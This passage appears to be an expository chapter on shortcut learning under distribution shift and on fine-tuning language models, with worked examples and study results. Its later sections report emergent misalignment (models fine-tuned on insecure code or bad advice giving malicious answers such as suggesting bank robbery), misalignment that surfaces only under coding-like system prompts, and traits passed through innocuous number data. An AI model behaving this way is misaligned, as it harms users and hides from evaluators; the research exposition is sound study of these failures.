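The background is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not under the conditions that matter. Many papers call such features spurious and the intended ones core. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) notes that relying on a spurious feature can lower the test loss while the correlation holds, and illustrates this with CIFAR-10 pictures of boats and trucks. This advantage disappears when the spurious and core features vary independently.

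### A bound with three terms

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on the damage. For two classes and any classifier h in a family,

new error ≤ training-distribution error + D + λ

The distance D is the largest difference between the old and new conditions in how often any two classifiers from the family disagree. The last term, λ, is the sum of the best shared classifier's errors on the two distributions, which is the lowest such sum for any classifier in the family.

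The proof takes three steps. If h is wrong on a new input, either the shared classifier is wrong too or the two disagree. So the error of h on new inputs is at most the shared classifier's error on new inputs plus the rate at which the two disagree there. Their rate of disagreement on new inputs is at most D higher than on training inputs. They can disagree on a training input only if one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement on training inputs is at most the sum of their training errors.

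In the cow example, suppose the family contains only the two rules. They disagree on 14% of the training images and 50% of the new ones, so D is 0.36. The best shared classifier is the animal rule, with an error of 0.10 on each set of images, so λ is 0.20.

| Rule | Training-distribution error | Bound on new error | Actual new error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Animal | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.10 |

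Both bounds hold, but the rule that does worse on the new distribution has the lower bound. D and λ are the same for every classifier in the family, so a classifier with lower error on the old distribution always has a lower bound.

People can estimate D without labels. In the example, they would only need to notice that the two rules disagree far more often on the new photographs. For larger families, Ben-David and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The better it does, the larger the distance. But estimating λ requires labels from the new conditions, which people usually don't have. Ben-David and colleagues assume that λ is small. They point out that if it is large, no classifier in the family does well on both distributions, so training on the old one can't be expected to produce a classifier that works on the new one.

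The estimate of D also needs a correction for sampling, which grows with the VC dimension of the family. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a million unlabelled inputs from each distribution, the correction is already about 0.68. For a deep network, with a VC dimension in the millions, the bound is vacuous. The bound is useful for separating the ways a shift can do harm, but one has to measure the amount of harm.

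### Rebuilt test sets

A model's accuracy can drop even when the shift in conditions is unintended. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took Flickr photos from about the same years as the originals and paid online workers, who followed the original instructions, to select those that showed the right object. Every model they tested did worse on the new images.

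| Model | Original test accuracy | New test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet, 152-layer ResNet | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% |

Chance can't explain drops this large, because the new ImageNet set has 10,000 images and its sampling error is about one point. The results also don't fit the pattern expected from reuse of the test set. Researchers had spent years choosing models by their scores on the same images, and if that had caused the drops, the newest models should have lost the most. But models that scored higher on the original test sets lost less. Each extra point on the original set went with 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues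 add that reuse could still have caused a loss that is the same for every model.

Their leading explanation is that the new images are slightly harder. To see how much the selection of images matters, they drew three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs. In the first, workers had picked out the intended object 73% of the time, close to the 71% for the original test set, and average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original. In the set made from the photographs that workers selected most often, it was 2.1 points higher. The scores are therefore very sensitive to a minor choice in collecting data, since the gap of 14 points is about as large as the whole range of accuracy among convolutional networks since AlexNet. The drop on the first set is still puzzling, though, because its selection frequency matched the original's.

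The drops are more similar across models on the probit scale, which converts an accuracy into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. On this scale the best ImageNet model falls by 0.36 and AlexNet by 0.31. Recht and colleagues show that this pattern would follow if each model had a fixed skill, each image had a normally distributed difficulty, and the new images were harder by a constant amount. They offer this as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

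In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models for the same pattern. Across 219 models, a straight line on the probit scale accounted for 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet set. The fit was nearly as good for satellite images from later years. Nearest-neighbour classifiers fell on the same line as deep networks, and training for longer or on more data moved a model along the line rather than above it.

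Once people know such a line, they can use accuracy before a shift to predict accuracy after it. Finding the line usually requires labels from the new conditions. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers an alternative, because the rate at which pairs of networks make the same prediction often follows nearly the same line, and measuring that rate requires no labels.

The linear relation between accuracy on the old and new distributions does not always hold. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue slides and tested them on slides from another hospital, which stained and scanned its samples differently. Models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals' slides scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new ones. Making strong random changes to the training images reduced this spread but did not remove it. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal,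 Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the relation can even reverse, so that models that do better on the old distribution do worse on the new one, when there are enough wrong labels and irrelevant features. A plausible reason is that a model has to put weight on irrelevant features to fit wrong labels, as in the small example of double descent, and that these weights do little harm until a shift makes the features larger.

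### Equal scores, different behaviour

Now suppose the animal also gives the right label in 95% of training images. The background rule and the animal rule then score the same on any test set from the training source, and something as arbitrary as the random starting weights may determine which rule a network comes closer to. On balanced backgrounds, the background rule scores 50% and the animal rule scores 95%.

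D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally good test scores. These models fail in different ways, whereas identically trained models should all fail in the same way when the shortcut is the better predictor, as in the original cow example.

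Researchers trained 50 copies of a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million other images. They then tested both groups on distorted versions of the ImageNet test images and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracies, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

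| Test images | ResNet | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The scores of the ResNet copies vary more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary images barely predicts its score on pixelated ones. The larger network is far more accurate under every distortion, but its copies still differ.

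In the same table, however, the seed changes the ResNet's accuracy by only a fraction of a point on ObjectNet, whose images are closer to what a camera might capture in practice, while the shift lowers it by dozens of points. Most of that drop is common to all the copies, so retraining in the hope of a better one would help little.

The evidence from medicine is suggestive. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from training. The copies differed more on these images than on the standard test set, and by more than the small sample of 287 images could easily explain. They also compared ten copies of a skin-disease model across four skin types. The variation looked larger than chance for only one type, with a p-value of 0.03. On pure noise, at least one of four tests would give a p-value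 that low about 11% of the time, and D'Amour and colleagues call the result exploratory.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. The researchers trained a convolutional network on Mount Sinai and NIH images together. They measured its AUC, the chance that it scores a random patient with pneumonia higher than a random patient without it, which is 0.5 for a network that guesses.

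The network's AUC was 0.931 on new images from the two training hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. But ranking patients only by their hospital gives 0.861 on the mixed test set, because most of the pneumonia cases come from Mount Sinai and most of the healthy patients from NIH. A network could easily rank patients this way, because the images reveal which hospital they came from. Zech and colleagues trained another network to name the hospital from the image, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time for both.

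The drop in Indiana mainly shows that an AUC of 0.931 was never a good measure of how well the network recognised pneumonia. The network's AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within NIH alone. In each of these tests, every patient came from the same hospital, so the network couldn't use the hospital to predict pneumonia. The Indiana AUC, which rests on just 39 cases of pneumonia, was no lower than these, so the drop is not good evidence that the network got worse there.

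An experiment by Zech and colleagues supports this reading. They drew new training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When one hospital had roughly ten times the rate of the other, performance on the mixed test set was higher than with an even split. Performance on the Indiana data did not improve.

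A more extreme case arose during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many research groups took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and those of other patients from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks this way, with 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. The networks did very well on held-out images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals. Simpler models had the same problem.

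To find the shortcuts, DeGrave and colleagues altered the images. Radiographers put a small letter on each X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the collections. When they swapped the markers of one positive and one negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell nearly 300-fold for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had far less effect. Moving a healthy patient's shoulders to the top edge of the image raised the odds about 700-fold. These results come from single images, but they show directly that the networks used features with no medical meaning.

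They also warn that a test at new hospitals can miss a shortcut. The patient's sex is as visible in a Spanish X-ray as in an American one, so if more men than women are infected in both places, a network that relies partly on sex will look accurate in both.

Better data has reduced some of these problems. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each search for one kind of shortcut. They detected differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. However, each network can only rule out the shortcut it looks for, and good curation does not prevent every shift in the data. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*,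 report that a COVID-19 model's AUC was 0.76 on its original data and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, which covered a longer period of the pandemic. A review a year into the pandemic found few models fit for clinical use. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason and warns that adding data does not necessarily help.

### Intended features, underweighted

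A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the intended feature. In the cow example, a model trained with cross-entropy that uses only the background reaches a loss of about 0.199 at best. Using the animal as well makes its predicted probabilities more accurate, which can lower the loss to about 0.119 even though accuracy stays at 95%. Gradient descent therefore favours learning both features.

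If each feature is +1 for "cow" and −1 for "camel", the best output weights are then 2.94 for the background and 2.20 for the animal. These are the logarithms of the odds that each cue is right, which are 19 to 1 and 9 to 1. The background has the larger weight, so it determines the answer whenever the two features disagree. But if someone keeps both features and refits only the output weights on photographs with balanced backgrounds, the background's weight becomes 0, the animal's stays at 2.20, and accuracy on such photographs rises from 50% to 90%.

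Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that real networks often behave like this. They ran one of their tests on Waterbirds, a dataset in which researchers had pasted water birds and land birds onto photographs of water and land. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a bird on the wrong background, so the background matches the bird 95% of the time, as in the cow example. The background rule in that example is right on 95% of all images but on none of the mismatched ones, which shows that average accuracy can be high even when a network fails on every mismatched image. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the network handles worst.

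| Training images | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, plain grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

All three networks recognise the birds about equally well when the background is removed, even the one whose training images included no birds in the wrong place. The networks had already trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so they may have started with most of the features they needed.

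A second test avoids this objection by starting from random weights. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and the intended feature, which was harder to classify, in its bottom half. When the top digit matched the label in every training image, the networks relied only on that digit and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A linear probe of their hidden activity could still identify the bottom half well if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck. When the top digit matched the label in 99% or 95% of training images, the probe succeeded for the vehicles too. This fits the calculation for the cow example, in which a background that always matches the label can bring the loss to zero by itself, and the animal adds nothing.

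*Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that linear probes like this one often score well at detecting a concept while relying on other features that accompany it. Kirichenko and colleagues trained their probe on images in which the top half gave no information about the bottom half, so their result can't be explained by the probe using one half to identify the other.

Their remedy is to keep the trained network, discard its last layer and fit a new one on a small set of examples in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label. They report that this matches or beats the best earlier methods on standard tests, and that on large ImageNet networks it reduces reliance on backgrounds and textures after minutes of computation. However, someone has to know what the shortcut is to collect such examples. Refitting can also lower accuracy on images from the original source. In the cow example, it fell from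 95% to 90%.

### Images whose labels look wrong

A feature can also predict the label on new images even though people can't see it. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. Researchers find these changes by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels instead of the weights. The network can then label a photograph of a dog "cat", even though the photograph looks unchanged.

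In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) built a training set of altered photographs. They took each CIFAR-10 training photograph, picked a class at random, changed the pixels slightly until a trained network assigned the photograph to that class, and labelled it with that class. To a person, about nine in ten of these labels are plainly wrong.

They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and about 95% for a network trained normally. The visible content of the training images was unrelated to their labels, so the network can only have learned from the tiny changes, and what it learned also worked on ordinary photographs.

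In a second version, the old label determined the new one, so every dog was relabelled as a horse, for instance. The visible content now predicted the training labels, and a network that relied on it would call real dogs horses and get almost everything wrong, but the accuracy was still 43.7%.

Ilyas and colleagues call such features non-robust. Unlike the hospital markers, they carry over to new photographs from the same source and stop working only when someone deliberately alters them. Training a network only to match labels does not penalize it for using them. The experiment shows that adversarial changes can consist of useful features, but not that all of them do.

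The labels look as wrong as those in the random-label experiment, but here they match a pattern that is really in the pixels.

### Remedies, and how well they work

One family of methods tries to reduce the distance D. Developers train the hidden layers so that a second classifier can't use their activity to distinguish inputs from the old and new conditions, which requires no labels for the new inputs. But suppose the hidden layers give cows in the old photographs the same representation as camels in the new ones, and vice versa. The two distributions then look identical and the training error can be zero, yet every new prediction is wrong. In the bound, λ has risen to 1. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) stresses that a smaller distance is not enough if no classifier does well on both distributions, and *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites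 measurements in which λ was much higher on features trained this way than on those of an ordinary pretrained network. DeGrave and colleagues point out that the method can't work for the COVID-19 collections, because the source of an image coincides with its label and removing all trace of one removes the other.

Training on artificial distortions gives limited protection against shifts in real data. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes, such as added noise, often carried over little or not at all to those shifts. Robustness to adversarial changes may not carry over either. Recht and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 model built to resist them, and its accuracy on the new test set was almost exactly what the trend among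 ordinary models would predict.

A few labelled examples from the new conditions help more. Ben-David and colleagues analyse training that gives weight α to errors under the new conditions and 1 − α to errors under the old ones. This weighted error differs from the error under the new conditions by at most (1 − α)(D + λ), which is 0.56(1 − α) in the cow example. A high α reduces this bias but makes the model depend more on a small sample. In their experiments on classifying the sentiment of texts, a suitable intermediate α did better than using either source alone or weighting all examples equally.

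Recent work still finds this problem, although much of the new evidence comes from small or artificial tests. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a task in which shape predicts the label about 85% of the time and colour's reliability varies. When colour was right in 98% of training cases but wrong in 98% of new ones, a model trained in the ordinary way scored 14% on the new cases. A model restricted to shape stayed near 85%, but someone had to choose that feature for it. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) argues for a much easier remedy, taking larger steps in training.

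Language models can learn shortcuts from words. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses 4,038 restaurant reviews, filtered so that every review that mentions the ambiance is positive and every other review is negative. A model trained on them learns to predict a positive review from the mention of ambiance. This shortcut fits the training data perfectly, because the labels don't distinguish "positive" from "mentions ambiance". The 4,279 test reviews all break the pattern, so a model that used only this shortcut would get every one wrong. When developers fine-tune a model on examples of good behaviour, the same kind of ambiguity can teach it broader lessons that they didn't intend.

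*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) says larger models or simple fine-tuning are unlikely to solve this easily, because minimising average loss favours any feature that predicts the label. It adds that current tools for reading hidden activity often fail to detect such features on data from new conditions. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists shortcuts in images, text and medical records, including the patient's race or gender, where high average accuracy hides poor results for a minority.

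The easiest safeguard is often a small labelled test set from the conditions that matter. The guarantee for test sets holds for any source, as long as the examples are fresh and independent. With 400 photographs with balanced backgrounds, the measured accuracy is within seven percentage points of the true accuracy for such photographs, with 95% confidence. That is enough to tell 50% accuracy from 90%, which no number of test images from the original source could do.

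## Fine-tuning language models on examples of wanted behaviour

After pre-training, a language model can continue almost any text, but it may continue a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers therefore fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are requests paired with the answers they want. No test set can cover everything users will later ask, so how the model generalises from these examples matters a great deal.

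Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same cross-entropy loss as pre-training, but counts it only on the tokens of the answer. For a request x and an answer with tokens y₁ to y_T, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, give the loss as

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

averaged over the examples. If the model gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11, or about 1.02.

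Unlike the family-tree network, which had to build its features from random weights, a pretrained model already has features for facts, styles and kinds of author. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples mostly changes how strongly these features affect the output. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-14B-Base on worked solutions to a toy arithmetic game. Its score on graduate-level science questions rose from 44.1% to 53.0%. The game contains no science, so the model must already have had the knowledge. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model carried over a way of working, such as checking a step and going back. Weaker models mostly copied the length of the solutions.

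### Memorising and generalising

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and gets a reward for good ones. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared RL with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on tasks whose rules changed after training.

One task is a card game in which the model must combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. The prompt gave jacks, queens and kings a value of 10 in training, and values of 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With a king, a 6 and two 4s, 10 + 6 + 4 + 4 works under the training rule, but the test rule needs a solution such as (13 − 6) × 4 − 4. The other task is navigating city streets, with compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test.

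Chu and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some initial SFT, then continued with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows the share of card hands solved or single navigation steps correct under the new rules.

| Task | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
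| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

SFT lowered every score, while RL raised them all, though by only three or four points on cards. During RL, the model also got feedback and could try again. When Chu and colleagues allowed only one attempt in the text version, the gain was just 0.48 points. Without the initial SFT, RL failed completely, because the model's rambling answers earned no useful reward.

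Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on attempts that included errors and feedback. The model still did badly under the new rule. They concluded that SFT itself, not its data, causes the memorising, though later researchers have disputed this.

Every training prompt in the card game had the same sentence about face cards, so a model that ignored the sentence could fit the answers as well as one that used it. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found that SFT taught models to ignore such sentences. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, with the moves always named up, down, left and right. When the prompt gave the moves new names, success fell from 98% to 0. When they kept the new names in the prompt but scored the answers by the old ones, success was 93%, so the model could still solve the puzzle but was ignoring the instruction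 to use the new names. Using randomly chosen names in each training prompt raised success with unseen names to 84–92%.

Their results for the card game, again with Qwen2.5-7B, are less favourable to this explanation.

| Training | Face cards = 10 | Face cards = 5 | Face cards = 11, 12, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 61% | 23% | 6% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 78% | 71% | 7% |
| SFT, written reasoning | 95% | 90% | 86% |
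| SFT, both | 96% | 93% | 89% |
| RL | 93% | 80% | 80% |

Varied prompts help when face cards count as 5, but they barely help under the rule that Chu and colleagues used, which requires arithmetic with numbers that never occur in training. Demonstrations that include written reasoning before the answer do help under that rule. The fixed prompt also can't easily explain the navigation result. "Forward" and "stop" are the same commands under both rules, so a model that only kept its old direction words should have got more than 1.3% of steps right. Lin and colleagues did not test navigation.

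The prompt was also fixed during RL, so the rewards couldn't train the model to use it. RL probably did better because it changes the model less and preserves more of its original ability to follow instructions. Lin and colleagues cite several studies that measured this. In their own tests, penalising departures from the starting model during SFT helped, but less than varying the prompts did.

Short training can also make SFT look worse than it is. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long, correct solutions. After one pass through the data, the model was better at mathematics but worse at following instructions. Over eight passes, several scores outside mathematics dipped and then recovered, and the science score reached 63.3%. Repeating problems helped more than adding new ones. With the same number of steps and batch size, eight passes through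 about 2,500 of the problems gave 59.9% on science, and one pass through all of them gave 46.8%. These figures compare the model with its own starting point, not with RL.

The same training made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests, sometimes after written reasoning that justified the answer as "for educational purposes". All 20,480 solutions were mathematically correct, and checking them would not have revealed this change.

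Hou and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning (RL) can outperform supervised fine-tuning (SFT) because it uses more data. In their experiments on mathematics problems, RL trained on eight of the model's own attempts at each problem, while SFT typically uses one correct solution. RL raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on tests outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one solution per problem did worse. SFT on about 138,000 attempts, as many as RL used, did about as well as RL, although some 98,000 had wrong final answers. When a tenth of the data came from a larger model, SFT did better than RL.

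These averages partly measure whether answers come in the expected format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, one of the SFT models scored 1.1%, far below what random guessing would score, so the scoring program probably could not read most of its answers.

In the two replies where SFT beat RL, by Lin and colleagues and by Hou and colleagues, the best demonstrations came largely from a model that had already been through RL. These results show that SFT can pass on a general skill and that its loss doesn't always lead to memorising, but not that developers could have got such good demonstrations without RL.

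*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) changes the loss instead of the data. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the example. Its slope is −1/p, which is 90 times as steep at a probability of 0.01 as at 0.9. To offset this, the paper gives less weight to examples the model predicts poorly.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can teach a model too narrow a lesson, so that it ignores its instructions, or one that is far too broad. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models fine-tuned on insecure code gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

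Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) report in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that the training set had 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that emergent misalignment was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

In the controls, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code when the request gave an educational reason for wanting it. The flawed code alone therefore doesn't cause the broad change. The same code can be harmful if it puts a security hole into someone's program without their knowledge, or helpful if they asked for a flawed program for a lesson. Nobody can therefore judge the effect of a training set from its answers alone.

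Wang and colleagues reproduced the result and extended it to advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers. The resulting models were broadly misaligned, while models trained on right answers were not. When someone asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtle errors had slightly more effect than obvious ones, which makes the problem hard to catch by skimming the data. RL that rewarded wrong answers also produced misalignment, so the effect isn't limited to SFT.

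The harm varies with the question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice and scored the harmlessness of its answers from 0 to 100. The average was about 68 on ordinary user questions and 48 on a set of 24 questions from Betley and colleagues. Zhang's team also fine-tuned models on real answers to chemistry questions from a public website. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment, but even the highest-rated ones caused some. Part of the effect may therefore come from fine-tuning eroding earlier safety training, whatever the examples contain.

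### Why a narrow lesson spreads

One explanation is that the broad solution is easier to reach, which would follow from gradient descent's preference for small changes. Suppose fine-tuning must raise the score of a harmful answer by 10, and two existing features can contribute. In the training examples, a general feature for "harm the user" has strength 3 and a narrow one for "insecure Python" has strength 1. If training adds weights a and b to them, the examples require

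3a + b = 10

The smallest change that achieves this is a = 3 and b = 1, with a norm of about 3.2. Using only the narrow feature requires b = 10, a change about three times as large. On an unrelated question where the general feature also has strength 3 and the narrow one is absent, the smallest change raises the harmful answer's score by 9, while the narrow-only change doesn't raise it.

The numbers are invented, but Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 for something similar in real models. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises their argument that the broad solution is more stable than the narrow one, reaches a lower loss and has more influence on the pre-training text.

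Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for alternative solutions by changing how the learning rate rose and fell during training. They compared pairs of runs to see how much better aligned the run with lower training loss could be. The largest difference was about 17 points out of 100 on the 24 questions, but only about 4 on 200 ordinary questions and about 2 on 320 questions about harmful behaviour, so most of the 17 points was probably noise. Lower training loss generally went with worse alignment.

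This agrees with the explanation but tests it only mildly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used one model, one dataset and the same loss for all these runs. In the calculation above, any schedule that converges from zero ends at a = 3 and b = 1, although the narrow solution fits equally well. Finding the narrow solution requires a different objective. For example, adding unrelated questions with harmless answers would require 3a = 0, which leaves only b = 10.

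The change to the weights can be tiny. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that a rank-one adapter is enough to cause emergent misalignment. For a table of weights with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, such an adapter has 10,000 adjustable numbers instead of 25 million. It can detect only one pattern in a layer's input, and it adds one fixed pattern to the output in proportion to how strongly the input pattern is present. This leaves very little room for new features, so the adapter must rely on those the model already has.

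Wang and colleagues searched for those existing features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits hidden activity into many features. They trained it on GPT-4o's activity as it processed pre-training text, then picked ten of the 2.1 million features that strongly controlled misalignment. Strengthening one, which they call the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found comparable features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and the web pages most closely associated with such features included stories about villains and domination.

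These interventions show that the features can cause misalignment, but it is less clear whether every harmful dataset works through the same features. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared the directions in which different datasets shift a model's hidden activity towards misalignment. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction, but the similarity between bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

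They also found that the fine-tuned models gave less harmful answers to test prompts that were further from the average training prompt, as measured in the original model's hidden activity. The rank correlation between distance and misalignment averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Presenting the same training content as code rather than as advice reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

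Li, Dai and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that worked best, so the correlation makes prediction look easier than it is. For three of the four datasets, the nearer prompts were also more open-ended, which could itself allow more harmful answers. Still, the result fits the calculation if the shared feature is weaker on more distant prompts. In that case, what the model learns from fine-tuning carries over to new prompts to the extent that the original model processes them similarly to the training prompts, and people can't judge that similarity by reading the examples.

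*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* concludes that the cause of the broad generalisation is still unsettled, because the evidence for each explanation comes from a different mix of models, data and training methods.

### Inoculation prompting

The educational control suggests a remedy. If a reason in the request changes what the answer implies, developers can add one on purpose. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training examples, then leave the instruction out when people use the model.

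Two papers with the same main title introduced inoculation prompting in October 2025. In one, *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time*, researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested without that instruction, the models showed no emergent misalignment.

In the calculation with two features, suppose the instruction already raises the harmful answer's score by 8. Training then has to add only 2, so the smallest change is a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, and the score on the unrelated question rises by 1.8 instead of 9. The other paper, *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (2025), sketches a similar theory. It also reports that instructions that bring out the trait more strongly before training suppress it better afterwards.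 Developers can therefore compare many instructions with little computation before fine-tuning.

Finding a strong enough instruction can be hard. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions often failed to bring out bad advice, possibly because the original model refused to give it. The best of ten rewordings told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor". The paper proposes using adapters for the same purpose.

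Prompts can also still bring out the trait. In the insecure-code experiment, the prompt "You are evil" brought the misalignment back. "You write insecure code" did so to some degree, and even "You write secure code" had some effect.

Further training on good examples can also leave some harmful behaviour in place. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o model that was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless behaviour. It gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test. When the system prompt resembled the coding data, however, it gave a substantial number on two of the eight questions. The harmless examples were not about code, so they did little to rule out harmful behaviour in that setting. A developer who knew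 only about the last 10,000 examples would have had no reason to test the model with such a prompt.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can acquire a trait from data with no visible connection to it, unlike the insecure code, in which a careful reader could find something harmful. They called this subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a teacher model a trait, for example by telling it to love cats, and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a student model on these answers. When asked, the student is more likely to name the teacher's favourite animal as its own. The effect appears most consistently when both models come from the same original model.

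Cloud and colleagues have a theoretical argument for this, and its main idea fits in one gradient step. Let the student have parameters θ₀ and the teacher θ₀ + δ, where δ is the small change that gave it the trait. On any input x, the teacher's output is higher than the student's by about

s = Σⱼ gⱼ(x)δⱼ

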